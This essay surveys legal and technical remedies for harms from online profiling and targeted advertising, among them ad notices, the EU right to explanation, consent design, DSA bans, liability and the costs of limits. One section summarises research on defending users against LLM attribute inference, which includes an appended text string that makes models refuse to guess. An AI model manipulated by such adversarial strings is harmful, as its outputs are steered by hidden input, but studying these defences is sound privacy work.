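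Notices may also become less useful as platforms take over from advertisers in choosing who sees an advert. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 adverts from 201 Facebook users. For 67% of the adverts for local businesses and services, the notice gave only generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's automated targeting is responsible, but Meta doesn't disclose which adverts use it.

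Even a perfect notice would explain only one advert, after it had appeared. It could help Marta spot that a company holds wrong information about her, but it would not show her which job adverts other people saw.

### The right to an explanation

European law gives people a stronger right when software makes an important decision about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

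The court also suggested telling customers how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have qualified with €200 more monthly income. Victims of profiling usually lack this comparison.

However, few social platform users can demand such an answer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the duty applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and TikTok uses the same wording when it states that it does no such profiling. Choosing a video or a boot advert would rarely qualify. The Austrian customer also knew that the company had turned her down, whereas someone who never sees a job advert has no refusal to ask about.

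People in the EU can request a copy of their data even when no such decision has been made. The copy shows more about what data a company holds than how the company uses it, and outsiders can't verify that it is complete.

### Letting people choose

Whether people agree to tracking depends heavily on how a company asks. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found that removing the "reject" button from the first page of a consent pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points in an experiment with 40 people. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) reported that only 0.23% of American advert views came from people who had opted out through the advertising industry's own scheme, which users had to seek out. When Apple made apps ask iPhone owners for permission in 2021, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that only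 about a quarter agreed. The schemes differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests the default affects the outcome more than people's views on tracking do.

Apple's change also provides rare evidence that less tracking reduces harm. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) compared American neighbourhoods before and after the change. A 10% higher share of iPhone users was associated with a fall of about 3% in financial fraud complaints. The drop could reflect fewer leaked records as much as less accurately targeted scam adverts. Either way, users did not need to know which app would have exposed them.

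Disputes over consent can last for years, as Meta's case in Europe shows. In November 2023 the company let EU users choose between paying for a service without adverts and agreeing to personalised ones. A year later it added a free option with less personalised adverts. According to the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), this option came late in the sequence of screens, and its wording was unclear and not neutral. In April 2025 the European Commission found that the 2023 version had broken the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, and fined Meta €200 million. According to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), Meta then undertook to offer a clearer choice from January 2026, more than two years after the first screens appeared. Users would choose between sharing all their data and sharing less for more limited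 personalisation.

Paying for an ad-free subscription doesn't stop all collection of advertising data either. Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026), in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, requested their own data before, during and after a month of ad-free subscriptions. Instagram removed four of seven files used only for advertising and Facebook removed five of twelve, but X removed none of six. Meta kept the categories it had inferred for advertisers, though it added no new ones. X continued to record when the researchers installed or logged into certain other apps. These results come from two people's accounts. In a survey of 255 EU residents, 69% thought platforms should collect less from subscribers, but only 17% expected them to.

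Facebook users can ask to see "less" of a subject they find painful. Castleman and Korolova told about half of their participants to do this for parenting or weight control, then compared how many related adverts the two groups saw.

| Topic | Used the "See less" control | Related adverts before | Related adverts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | No | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Parenting | Yes | 16.3% | 13.9% |
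| Weight control | No | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Weight control | Yes | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the control, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People who used the control did better on both topics, by 8.5 and 5.6 percentage points, and each participant supplied at most 22 adverts. The rise in weight-control adverts probably came partly from the study's design, because the researchers sent many participants to the websites of companies selling such products. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could see a similar rise after looking up a gym. The control was built to stop advertisers from picking an interest category, but software that relies on browsing can reach the same person without one.

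Better-designed choices would not solve the problem of other people's data, since Marta's refusal does not bind the people who resemble her.

### Rewriting posts to block inference

People can also change what they publish. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that edits a comment before its author posts it. One language model guesses the author's traits and explains its reasoning, while another finds the words that most influence such guesses. A third then rewrites the revealing parts, and the process repeats. On two collections of invented comments, the best version cut GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing traits from about 71% to 27% on one and 34% on the other.

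The researchers also end a comment with a string of text that makes a model refuse to guess. With both steps, accuracy fell below 5% on the open models they tested, whose inner workings anyone can examine. But finding the string requires the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, which the researchers did not have for GPT-4o or Gemini. Strings made for one model often worked on others, although someone trying to profile a user could delete the added text.

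Rewriting posts to hide personal traits is a sensible precaution for someone with a specific secret, such as a person hiding from a violent former partner, but it is a poor general defence. A taxi driver's story about passengers loses its point if nobody can tell that the author drives a taxi. Newer models may also detect traits in rewritten text that older models missed, and rewriting does not hide what clicks, purchases and old posts reveal.

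### Forbidding certain uses

The Digital Services Act now bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion, and profiled adverts to anyone the platform is reasonably certain is under 18. These bans protect children without requiring parents to predict which advert will hurt their child. But the law counts content as an advert only if somebody pays the platform to promote it, so a brand can avoid the bans by paying an influencer instead.

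Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested how much this matters on TikTok. They created three pairs of accounts, each with a teenager and a young adult who shared an interest, and recorded 7,095 videos over ten days. The table shows how often commercial videos matched the teenagers' interests. "Other commercial posts" are mostly promotions their creators had not labelled.

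| Teenager's interest | Adverts bought from TikTok that matched | Other commercial posts that matched | The same topic in such posts shown to the other two teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Fitness | None shown | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |

TikTok appears to have followed the ban, though the evidence is only 28 official adverts. But the feed closely matched other promotions to what each teenager had watched. The adults' feeds did the same, so the matching was not aimed specifically at children. TikTok's recommender system seems to treat an unlabelled promotion like any other video, and an account that watches only beauty videos gets more of them. Real teenagers have several interests, so the match would probably be looser for them. Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define adverts by their commercial purpose,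 and to require platforms to find and label the ones that creators don't declare.

Limits on purpose and time could deal better with uses that nobody has thought of yet. The GDPR requires companies to collect data for stated purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in Max Schrems' case against Meta that the company may not use all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data. If a record has a 1% chance of a harmful new use each year, keeping it for two years instead of 20 cuts the total risk from 18% to 2%, whatever the harm turns out to be. But these limits work only if a company can find the data and control their use, and in 2021 Facebook's engineers doubted that it could.

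*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes regulating the inferences themselves. Before drawing a risky inference, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. People could then challenge the result. A lender that judged intelligence by a liking for curly fries would struggle on all three points, as would an employer that rejected everyone flagged by the hypothetical model that was wrong about three in four of them. However, the company would make the first judgement about whether its own inferences were risky and reasonable. EU law does not contain this right in the form proposed.

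European regulators are also turning to the design of feeds. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found Instagram's and Facebook's addictive features, including personalised recommendations, in breach of the Digital Services Act. That finding was apparently not final, because in November Stolton and Volpicelli's *EU Plans Crackdown on Addictive Social Media, Bot Features* (2026) still described an investigation. The draft Digital Fairness Act they had seen would let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. The Commission planned to present the proposal on November 11, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree before it becomes law. If people have to look for the off switch, few may use it, as happened with the advertising industry's opt-out.

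### Making companies check

Companies can look for harm that users would never notice, and the law increasingly requires them to. The evidence so far suggests that a duty to assess risks achieves little without a measurable target. A settlement announced in 2011 required Facebook to undergo regular privacy assessments, and it was still in force when Kogan's app collected data on millions of people's friends. EPIC obtained the assessments only in heavily redacted form and went to court for the rest. By contrast, Meta's system for evening out who sees housing adverts had a numerical target and an outside reviewer, and it met the terms of a separate settlement.

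In its preliminary findings of December 3, the European Commission suggested that Meta tackle scam adverts by verifying who is behind adverts, letting users report suspected scams in bulk, and sharing warning signs with banks. None of these measures requires anyone to predict which users will fall for a scam.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, though EPIC counts 19 states with their own. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use software to make significant decisions, for example on loans, housing or jobs. From January 2027, these businesses must notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. But the rules exclude advertising from "significant decisions", so this part of them would not cover a platform that steers job adverts away from women.

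### Making companies pay

A company that has to pay for every harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But to make it pay, victims need to know that they were harmed, who harmed them and how. If an employer turns Marta down because of information it bought from a data broker, she may never learn that the broker exists.

Victims can lose even when everyone agrees that a platform caused harm. In the earlier invented example, profiling raises the yearly rate of hospital stays for eating disorders from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 users. On a platform with a billion users, that means 120,000 patients, of whom 100,000 would have fallen ill anyway. For a patient about whom nothing else is known, the chance that profiling was responsible is

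(1.2 − 1.0) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

A civil claim has to be more likely true than not, so all 120,000 would lose on these figures alone, and the platform would pay nothing for the 20,000 stays it caused. A patient can do better with personal evidence, such as records of what she watched before she became ill, and the young woman in Los Angeles convinced a jury. But most of that evidence belongs to the platform.

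People who are wrongly labeled face another obstacle in American courts. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled on a class of 8,185 of the people it had marked. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the error, but the Court found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from it. A person may therefore have no claim over a wrong label in a database until somebody uses it, and may not find out when that happens.

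Fixed damages avoid this problem, so Flo's users could sue Meta without showing any loss. But the total may bear little relation to the harm done, and could ruin a company whose mistake hurt nobody. Regulators can also fine a company without identifying victims, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' data. Matching a fine to the harm would require an estimate of how many people were hurt, which is harder to make if the company never measured it. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to test for harm.

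### What strict limits would cost

The best evidence on what advertisers would lose comes from *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), by Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, a team that included Meta staff. Using experiments with a large number of advertisers, they estimated that the typical cost of winning a new customer would rise by 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19, if Meta could no longer use data from other companies' websites and apps. A shop that earns $50 from each new customer would go from a profit of about $6 on each to a loss of about $10. Large brands can fall back on television and name recognition, but a new tent maker may have no other affordable way to find campers.

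Limits on profiling can also leave users with fewer or worse free services. Johnson and colleagues found that adverts shown to people who had opted out of tracking earned 52% less. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but some of those that never appeared might have become popular. Less personalisation can also make a feed worse. In 2020, Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked one.

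These figures are for broad limits on collecting data, and narrower bans would probably cost much less. Forbidding employers and insurers to use scores derived from social media would not affect Marta's tent adverts. It would cost insurers little if they don't already use such data to set prices, as American life insurers reported in 2023. A ban on sensitive profiling would have greater drawbacks, because a small charity for people with a rare disease needs to find them, and some of those people would be glad to see its adverts.
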